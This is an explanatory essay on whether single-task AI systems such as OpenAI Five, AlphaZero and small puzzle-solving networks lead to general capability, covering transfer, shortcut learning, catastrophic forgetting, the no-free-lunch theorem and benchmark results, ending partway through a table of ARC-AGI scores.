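# Single-task AI systems: whether they can lead to general capability, and whether they pay

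## The argument against single-task systems, stated in steps

A single-task AI system is a program that does one job, such as playing Go, predicting how a protein folds, ranking adverts or solving one kind of grid puzzle. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data, and people use them for many tasks that their makers never listed in advance. Critics often argue that single-task systems are a dead end because their skill does not carry over to other problems. On this view, they bring nobody closer to general capability, which is the ability to do, or quickly learn, a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The critics add that these systems earn too little for anyone to keep funding them. This argument combines several claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

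OpenAI Five is a good example of a single-task system. OpenAI spent ten months training it to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. It can do nothing else. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that at each step the program receives about 16,000 values describing the state of a Dota 2 match and returns one action in that match. It can't be given a chess problem, because it has no input for a chess position. Even within Dota 2, it handled only 17 of the 117 playable characters.

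### Three ways to be narrow

"Narrow" can describe a system's objective, its data or its design, and these come apart.

A system's objective is whatever its training rewards. OpenAI Five was rewarded for winning and for smaller things, such as collecting resources. Team members chose these smaller rewards based on their familiarity with the game. Its data came entirely from Dota 2, where it played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest. Its design is harder to classify because only part of it was specific to Dota 2. The learning algorithm was a standard form of reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), but hand-written rules decided the order in which characters bought items and steered the courier that carries them.

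A single-task system, strictly defined, is one whose training data, objective and design all serve one task. Many well-known systems meet only part of that definition. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi, has a broad design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for all three games, with no tuning for any one of them. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, using only data from that game.

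Wang, Selbst and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) that a language model technically trains on one specific task, predicting missing words. But the text it trains on is broad. To fill gaps in arbitrary sentences, the model has to build some internal representation of language, which then serves many tasks it wasn't trained for. So a narrow objective is not enough to make a system single-task.

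| System | Objective | Data | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer, 1997) | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| OpenAI Five | narrow | narrow | mixed |
| One trained copy of AlphaZero | narrow | narrow | broad |
| Language model, first stage of training | narrow | broad | broad |

The middle two rows are hard to classify. A finished AlphaZero chess network is, for practical purposes, a single-task system because it can play only chess, but the method used to train it is much more general.

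### Skill, and the ability to acquire skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) is the best-known statement of the technical objection to single-task systems. François Chollet, then at Google, separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and uses the word "intelligence" only for the second. He defines it as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

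People confuse skill at a task with general learning ability because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general learning ability to become good at it, and we can fairly infer that the same ability would have worked on other things. A machine may have become skilled in another way. Chollet describes how developers can give a program skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

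Chollet's thought experiment for the second route is a lookup table. Suppose a program stores every game situation it has seen, along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. If developers can generate unlimited data, as they can for any video game, the table will eventually play as well as they want. But it never gets better at generalising, because that depends entirely on its fixed rule for judging similarity. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019, including OpenAI Five, resembled such a table. They could handle new examples of a familiar task, which he calls local generalisation. They lacked broad generalisation, which a robot would need to make coffee in a kitchen it had never entered, and were even further from extreme generalisation, which covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with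 old ones. He allowed that later methods derived from deep learning might generalise better, but said that beating humans at one more game could not show that they did.

If skill is the wrong thing to measure, one alternative is the resources a system uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the third version of a benchmark series that Chollet began, counts the moves a system needs to solve an environment on first contact and compares the count with a human baseline. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

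A test of skill acquisition can turn into one more task to specialise in. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection, warning that the benchmark may end up measuring aptitude at a certain class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's safeguard is that neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks beforehand. How well that works presumably depends on how far the hidden tasks differ from the public ones. The objection is serious for anyone who treats a benchmark score as general intelligence. It weakens the distinction itself much less, because the distinction would still hold if a particular test failed.

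### Moving the system and moving the method

"Transfer" means better performance on one task because of training on another. Disputes about single-task systems often use the word for two different events.

In system transfer, the trained system itself works on a new task, with little or no retraining. AlphaZero fails by this standard. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. In method transfer, the training recipe works on a new task, but somebody has to train a new system from scratch. AlphaZero clearly succeeds by this standard, because the same recipe worked for three games.

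OpenAI Five is a similar but less expected case. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They used the same distributed training code as OpenAI Five, "without any modifications", but the hand's network had learned nothing from Dota 2. Its experience came from a simulated hand, and a new reward tracked how much closer each movement brought the block to its target angle, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

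This shows that the code was useful for more than a video game. It is not evidence that OpenAI Five was general, because the flexibility came from the engineers and their tools. To apply the method to the new task, people built the simulator, chose the reward and ran the training again. Chollet makes the same point when he distinguishes a program from the process that produces it.

Wang and colleagues observe that developers usually rebuild a task-specific model to use it for a new task, whereas they can take a general-purpose model that already works and fine-tune it (train it further on data for that task). Wang and colleagues concede that developers can adapt task-specific models too, but say that rebuilding them is usually more straightforward.

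### The five steps

In the argument below, steps 1 and 2 are technical, and steps 3 and 4 are economic.

1. Skill at one task does not carry over to other tasks.
2. More compute, meaning more processing spent on training, does not change that.
3. Single-task systems earn little.
4. Nobody pursues research that earns little.
5. Therefore, single-task systems are useless.

The two strands are independent. A program might earn a fortune even if it can only rank adverts, or never find a customer even if it picks up new tasks quickly. Evidence about transfer therefore has no bearing on the economic claims, and vice versa.

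Within the technical strand, step 2 depends on step 1, since there is nothing for compute to change if skill already carries over. But step 1 does not establish step 2. Skill might fail to carry over in every system trained so far and still begin to do so in one a thousand times larger. Within the economic strand, step 4 is a claim about how companies, governments and universities behave. It could be false even if every single-task system lost money, because somebody might fund the work for knowledge or prestige.

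Even if steps 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion in step 5 needs a further premise about what "useful" means, because none of the four steps mentions usefulness. Steps 1 and 2 imply that a single-task system will not turn into a general one. They concern only system transfer, so the methods people invent while building it might still help someone else build a general system. Steps 3 and 4 imply that funding will dry up, but a program that already works will keep working after the funding ends.

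If "useful" means "leads to general capability", the economic strand of the argument is irrelevant, and a program that reliably predicts protein shapes counts as useless to the biologist who relies on it, which is odd. If "useful" means "earns money for its makers", the technical strand is irrelevant. Both strands matter if a system is useful only when it leads to general capability or earns enough for somebody to keep paying for it. Under that definition, the conclusion follows if one also grants that the methods do not lead to general capability.

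But that premise is hard to accept. It rules out spillovers, which are the benefits of research to people who didn't pay for it. It also rules out the ordinary meaning of "useful", which is doing a job that somebody wants done. A chess program that earns nothing and can only play chess is useful to someone who wants a game. Chollet criticizes narrow benchmarks, but he agrees with the ordinary meaning here. He calls task performance "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure of success" when the task itself is the goal.

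### Who has held which steps

No single author is known to hold all five steps. Chollet comes closest to holding all the technical steps, although his version of step 2 is about data. He argues that more data improves skill at the task without improving generalisation, and that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives as examples Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which was publicized as a step towards something general. She borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to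 climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. She also describes transfer, as of 2021, as a "still-open problem", which is a mild form of step 1. She takes no side on step 2, reporting that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough. GPT-3 is an odd example because it learned from broad text. Her criticism covers more than single-task systems, and a reader can accept it about Deep Blue without accepting it about language models.

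Richard Socher, the founder of the search company You.com and a former chief scientist at Salesforce, told the news site VentureBeat in January 2022 that when AI solved chess "it just got good at chess", which is step 1. He added that game-playing systems had not really created value outside their games, which is close to step 3, though he did not mention revenue. He also granted that games had given researchers interesting new ideas, which is hard to reconcile with step 5. The same article quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who in 2018 called systems like AlphaZero a stepping stone to general AI. His reason was that games are a convenient place to develop algorithms. The two views are compatible, because Hassabis was defending method transfer and Socher was denying system transfer.

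The position of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is the hardest to classify. He liked to quote the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. According to *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), researchers seem to have meant that chess is simple and familiar, yet work on it can produce valid knowledge about more complex systems. McCarthy complained that computer chess had stopped producing such knowledge. He wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that it was as if geneticists had organised fruit fly races and put their efforts into breeding winners.

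McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), a review written for *Science* just after Deep Blue's victory, describes how human chess players ignore unpromising moves, reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a parallel position, and divide the board into regions. Early programs did the first two, but programmers dropped them because fast computers could win tournaments without them. To show what was lost, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs built on the principles of the day could not search it deeply. This is an example of step 1, and it happened because computing power had replaced mechanisms that might have carried over to other tasks. McCarthy also thought a Go program would have to divide the board as people do, but AlphaZero later mastered Go with general-purpose search and self-play.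 Its network may do something equivalent internally, but nobody had to program it in.

McCarthy's evidence on the economic steps is mixed. He blamed commercial interest for distorting computer chess, which suggests that chess programs could make money. He also recalled justifying a student's work on chess to a programme manager at DARPA, the American military research agency. The manager accepted the explanation but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. Money was evidently available, but the manager was embarrassed for the agency to be seen spending it on chess.

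McCarthy rejected step 5. In the draft abstract of *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he granted that elephants are more useful than fruit flies. Geneticists experiment on the flies anyway, he wrote, because a thousand fit in a bottle and a new generation takes two weeks.

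## Why skill at one task tends to stay there

Step 1 of the argument is that skill at one task does not carry over to others. Trained systems behave this way for at least four reasons, which are worth separating because engineers can do a good deal about some and very little about others.

### Training rewards only what the task needs

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the network's errors on the training data. This strengthens features that reduce those errors but does nothing to strengthen features that would help only with other tasks.

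Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position alone.

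The network could have classified the training pictures correctly using at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Shape fits the training pictures no better than the other two, and people prefer it because they have seen stars in other places. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like the one based on position a shortcut, meaning that it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere.

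Shortcuts do more harm because cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, puts little pressure on a network to keep learning after it finds one. The push on the network's score for the correct answer equals one minus the probability the network already gives that answer. The push is 0.4 when that probability is 60% and 0.01 when it is 99%. A network that has reached 99% using position alone is therefore under almost no pressure to learn to detect shapes.

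The same thing happens outside toy problems. One classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. More data from the same source rarely helps, according to Geirhos and colleagues. If the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, more photographs from the same source will mostly show cows on grass too.

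Missing features are a problem even when there is no shortcut. Suppose that stars and moons always appeared in their corners wherever anyone used the network. The rule about position would then be perfectly reliable, but the network would still have no shape detector for a task that needed one.

### The parts that people build by hand

Some of a system's skill is outside its weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* is useful here because it lists all the knowledge of the games that DeepMind built into AlphaZero. Several of these parts differ from game to game:

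| Part of AlphaZero | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each input grid | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Number of input grids | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the output can express | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Setting for random exploration | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The input is a stack of grids, each recording one kind of fact, such as where the player's pawns are. Some grids record facts that matter only because of a particular rule, such as whether castling is still legal. The output also follows the rules, with 73 kinds of move for each of the 64 squares on a chessboard: 56 in straight lines or diagonals, 8 for knights and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen.

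DeepMind also gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of each game. AlphaZero chooses a move by trying out sequences of moves in the simulator, which works out each new position, detects the end of the game and scores the result. The network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, but the search could not look ahead without the simulator. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which assumes two players and a definite result. DeepMind made two smaller choices as well, setting the amount of exploration according to the number of legal moves in a typical position and limiting the length of games.

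The learning rule, the search procedure and the general layout of the network do not depend on the game. But this core once relied on the symmetry of Go. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go, rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. DeepMind dropped this step because pawns move only forwards, so a chess position turned upside down is a different problem.

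The trained weights are harder to reuse than the code. Suppose an engineer wants to feed a chess position into a trained Go network, which takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 as input. She could pad the chess grids to that size and discard the extra ones. But a grid that used to mean "my stones" would now mean "my pawns", and training has fitted the weights that process it to the way stones surround each other.

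The choice of format matters less when it is made before training starts. For chess and shogi, DeepMind also tried a plain list of moves instead of the grids. The final results were almost identical, although training was slightly slower.

### Catastrophic forgetting

An obvious way to broaden a single-task system is to train its network on a second task. By default, the network then loses its skill at the first. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

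A network with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show how training on one task can undo another. Task A needs the weights to add up to 2, and task B needs u to equal 3. Suppose training on A ends with u = 1 and v = 1. Training on B then raises u to 3 and leaves v unchanged, because v has no effect on B's error. The weights now add up to 4, so the network fails at A. Setting u = 3 and v = −1 would have satisfied both tasks, but training on B didn't lower v because it didn't measure the error on A.

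Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, produced the same effect with images of handwritten digits. For each task they shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed random order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. As soon as training switched to the second task, the error on the first climbed steeply. They also trained a program on sets of ten Atari games, switching from one game to another. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1.

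Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises the network for changing weights that mattered to the old task. While it learns task B, the network minimises

error on B + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of weight i and aᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ estimates how much performance on A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to A. When the researchers made the pull equally strong for every weight, the network kept much of its skill at A but could not learn B properly. With the strength adjusted for each weight, the Atari program learned several games, although it also had a few weights reserved for each game and a component that identified which game it was playing.

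*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. The two-weight example shows how this can happen. Task A depends equally on u and v, so both get the same spring. Task B pulls u towards 3 while u's spring pulls it back towards 1, and nothing pulls v away from 1. The weights settle on a compromise that solves neither task.

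Mixing examples of task A into the training for task B works better, because the network's error on A then counts again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew this but considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks, because it requires storing data from every task. Language models can avoid this by generating the examples themselves. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million weights to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add and keep only the last three digits. Ordinary training wiped out each earlier skill. In a second run, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the old tasks before each new one, and when these were mixed into the training, the model forgot nothing. A Go program could presumably do something similar by playing against itself, as long as it kept its simulator.

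The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that language models forgot less when they learned new tasks through reinforcement learning than when they were trained on supplied answers, and they did as well or better on the new tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the data, since in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own outputs.

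Some skills that seem forgotten may still be there. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning biases how a model identifies the task it is given but does not erase the underlying ability. If that is right, tests can overstate how much a model has forgotten.

### Tasks that pull in opposite directions

Training a network on both tasks at once prevents forgetting, but it can cause negative transfer, where the network does worse on one task than if it had trained on that task alone.

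Suppose two tasks share two weights. At some point in training, task A's error falls fastest when the weights move in the direction (4, 1), or four units on the first weight for every unit on the second. For task B, the best direction is (−2, 1). Each direction is the task's gradient (the slope of its error with respect to each weight) with the signs reversed, so that it points toward lower error. Joint training adds the two directions and moves the weights along (2, 2).

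Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives the effect on each task:

- For A, 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10.
- For B, −2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = −2.

With a step size of 0.01, A's error falls by about 0.10 and B's error rises by about 0.02. If B had trained alone, the same step size would have cut its error by about 0.05. The two tasks' gradients have the same sign for the second weight but opposite signs for the first, and the first weight moves in the direction that reduces A's error because A's gradient is larger.

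Task B can recover from one bad step, because A's gradient usually shrinks as A's error does, so later steps may favour B. The harm lasts only if no setting of the weights suits both tasks, or if training fails to find one. The clearest case is when the two tasks need different answers for the same input. If one task is to say whether a digit is even and the other whether it is greater than four, the digit 2 needs both a yes and a no. No network can give both answers unless the input indicates which question applies. The arithmetic problems that Marek and colleagues used avoid this clash because each begins with the name of the operation.

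Networks can also use different weights for different tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured which weights mattered for each digit task in a network trained with their method. When two tasks shuffled the pixels in only a small patch of the image, they relied on much the same weights. When the shuffling covered most of the image, the tasks used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where the digit labels were the same for both.

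### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from mathematics. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem as evidence that every problem needs its own specially designed learner.

The no free lunch theorem concerns a finite set of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, where every labelling of the whole set is equally likely. Any learner that sees the correct labels of some inputs has an expected accuracy of exactly 50% when it predicts the others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit this result to Wolpert (1996) and Schaffer (1994).

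With three inputs there are eight possible labellings. The learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. The table compares two rules:

| True labels | "Copy the second label" | "Always guess 0" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | right |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | right |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | wrong |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
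| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Both rules are right four times out of eight, and so is any other rule. If the learner sees 0 and then 1, for example, the two labellings left, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1, are equally likely, so either guess has an even chance of being right. The same holds for the other three pairs of labels the learner might see.

The result depends on all labellings being equally likely, so that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Suppose instead that the three inputs lie in a row and that the label changes at most once along it. This rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Copying the second label is now right in four cases out of six, while always guessing 0 is right in only three.

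Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data have this kind of structure. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Fewer than one in a million random sequences of a given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two standard image collections, most sets of labels shrank by far more than random labels would.

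Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of data share structure. They turned each row of data tables, such as records of airline delays, into an image with one pixel per column, then trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted well even though the tables have no spatial layout to exploit. The researchers conclude that the theorem is not directly relevant to building real models. They trained a new network for each table, so their experiment is evidence only that the method transfers.

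Another version of the theorem, which Goldblum and colleagues credit to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), does not assume that all labellings are equally likely. It guarantees that for every learner there is some task that it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly. But it gives no reason to think anyone will ever need to do that task.

Neither version favours specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to defend specialisation, but the 50% average applies to specialised and general learners alike. A specialised learner beats that average on its own task because its assumptions fit the task, and a general learner can beat it on many tasks if its assumptions fit what those tasks have in common.

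### Which of these limits engineers can remove

Engineers have already replaced many of the hand-built parts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search needed the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learned to predict what it needed for planning and used the rules only to list the legal moves in the current position. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari games. People still had to choose the input format and supply a score to maximise, and it is hard to see how engineering could remove the need for some measure of success.

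Replacing the simulator also left the first problem unsolved. MuZero's internal model only has to predict rewards, good moves and the likely outcome. Its training doesn't require it to keep enough information to reconstruct the screen, so it may discard details that another task would need.

Forgetting is largely an engineering problem until the network is full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and afterwards it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, whereas a model of the same size trained on far less text could. Even when trained on both languages together, the small model could not do well at both. A larger network or a clear signal of which task applies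 can therefore reduce negative transfer, but some will remain once the network is full.

Researchers still disagree about why models forget and whether larger models forget more. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses a finding by Springer and colleagues that longer initial training makes later forgetting worse. Limited capacity is one possible explanation, but the paper focuses on how the training algorithm changes the weights. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less, whereas a study by Luo and colleagues, listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that forgetting gets worse as models grow. The two results may be compatible, because Marek and colleagues compared models that started out equally good, while larger models usually start out better and so can lose more.

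Shortcuts are the hardest problem to fix. Engineers can block a shortcut they know about. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have used the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. Robotics researchers vary the colours, textures and lighting in their simulators so that a robot cannot rely on them. But each fix uses knowledge that was not in the original training data. When two rules agree on every training example, no number of such examples can show which rule the designers wanted.

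The lack of features for other tasks is also inherent in training that rewards only one task. The direct fix is to train on other tasks too, but the system then no longer has a single task.

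## Trained systems tested outside their task

The obstacles in the previous section are reasons to expect a trained system to do badly when its task changes, but we can't tell from them how big the change has to be. Researchers have tested changes ranging from moving one object by a few pixels to setting entirely new puzzles.

### Small changes to a familiar game

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained an A3C agent, a leading form of deep reinforcement learning at the time, on the standard game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. One alteration raised the paddle by a few pixels, and another put a wall in the middle of the screen. In the "moving target" version, a group of bricks reappeared somewhere else whenever the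 ball hit it. The juggling version had no bricks, only three balls to keep in play.

The table gives average scores per game. The last column is for the researchers' own system, the Schema Network.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
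| Moving target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Juggling | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C learns which action to take in each situation, and the right action changes when a wall appears. A Schema Network learns rules about objects, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and uses them to plan its moves. It had trained only on a smaller version of Breakout, but the altered games kept the same rules, so it could plan for each one without further training.

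Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so their results don't show how far its score fell when the paddle was raised. A3C had also trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play at 60 frames per second, and its scores varied widely from game to game. Kansky and colleagues invented the rival system in the comparison, though they favored A3C by averaging only the best two of its five training runs.

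Another of their tests is less open to the objection about training time, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours earned a point, and bricks of two other colours lost one. During training the colours were mixed at random. In the test, the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other, so an agent that had learned what the colours meant should have aimed at the good half. A3C showed no preference for either half. It averaged −3.80 from images alone and 1.55 with object labels, against 5.77 for the Schema Network. Scores from individual games overlap considerably, but the averages differ in the same direction as in the other results.

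These experiments are better evidence against A3C than against single-task systems in general, because the Schema Network also trained on one game and could still play the altered versions. However, the researchers gave it objects that were already identified, and every test was a version of Breakout.

### Unusual opponents

A game-playing system can face new opponents under the same rules. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to see whether creative play could beat it. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and won 42. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins for its program. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or about 99%.

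This is good evidence that the program had no easily found weakness in the restricted game. It isn't evidence about the full game, because people still had to choose from the 17 supported characters and do without several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. The pool may have been kept small partly to save training time. In early training, a pool of 80 characters slowed learning by only about 20%, though that doesn't show that a program trained on 80 would have beaten the world champions.

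Four days of public play can miss a weakness that a more systematic search would find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such a search. The researchers trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In the attack that worked best, a group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, and KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until the attacker captures it. The attack succeeded even when KataGo examined up to about ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the flaw is not limited to one network.

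KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped but left KataGo vulnerable. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. The developers then added positions from that attack, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version using 65,536 visits per move. The new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes, all of which a human could handle easily.

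The board, rules and aim in these games were the same as in training. KataGo's skill evidently covers less than its task description suggests, because it learned from positions that come up when strong programs play themselves, and these rings are rare there. But an attacker that can play unlimited games against a frozen opponent is an extreme test. Human champions may have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by practising against a frozen copy of a champion. The results are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary opponent would find the flaw by chance.

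### Games the system has never seen

Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argue that each of the main approaches to game-playing AI has its own problem with new games, according to *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of their paper by the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can fail after even a change of colour or position. Programs that plan ahead, as chess programs do, are more flexible, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models do poorly at unfamiliar games. When they succeed at well-known ones, they often depend on software written for that game, which interprets the state of play, manages the model's memory and carries out its moves.

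Togelius and his colleagues propose the demanding standard that a system should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The summary gives no figures, so it is more useful as a statement of their position than as evidence for it.

Its claim about language models is also dated. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The surrounding software still matters a great deal, as Togelius and his colleagues say, but a flat claim that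 AI cannot play a new game is out of date. Their argument may still hold for commercial video games, which are much longer and more complex. GPT-6 Astra is also a general-purpose model, so its score is not evidence that a single-task system, such as a Go program, can learn to play other games.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

Researchers have analysed two small puzzle-solving networks more thoroughly than most single-task systems. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network with 27 million weights that learned very hard Sudoku, 30 by 30 mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles from only about 1,000 examples of each. The paper described the network as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems". *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and scored higher.

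A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. These two networks fill in the whole grid at once and then revise it. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps three things in memory: the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes, which are just a block of numbers. It revises the answer as follows:

1. It updates the notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the current notes.
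2. It uses the notes to update the answer.
3. It does steps 1 and 2 three times in total, which makes one round of improvement.
4. It goes through up to 16 rounds, each starting from the answer and notes that the last one left.

During training, the algorithm compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights, so the network is trained to improve answers at every stage from blank to nearly right. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is similar but has two networks, a fast one for details and a slow one for the overall plan. Wang and colleagues based this arrangement on the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the second network wasn't needed, and that using one network for both jobs raised accuracy on the hard Sudoku test from 82.4% to 87.4%.

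People train a separate copy for each kind of puzzle. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which examines the inner workings of the larger model, uses one released copy for Sudoku and another for mazes. The model's design also needs adjusting between puzzles. The version of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes when trained on them. Another version, which combines information from different parts of the grid using the attention mechanism found in language models, solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. The method therefore transfers between puzzles, but an engineer has to choose the right variant for each.

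The ARC-AGI puzzles are a harder test of the claim about general reasoning, because every task has its own rule. Each task shows two or three pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. ARC-AGI-2 works the same way as ARC-AGI-1 but is much harder. Anyone can download the public evaluation tasks, but the ARC Prize Foundation keeps a semi-private set off the internet to check developers' claimed scores.

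| System | Test set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | public evaluation | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | semi-private | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | public evaluation | 44.6% | 7.8% |

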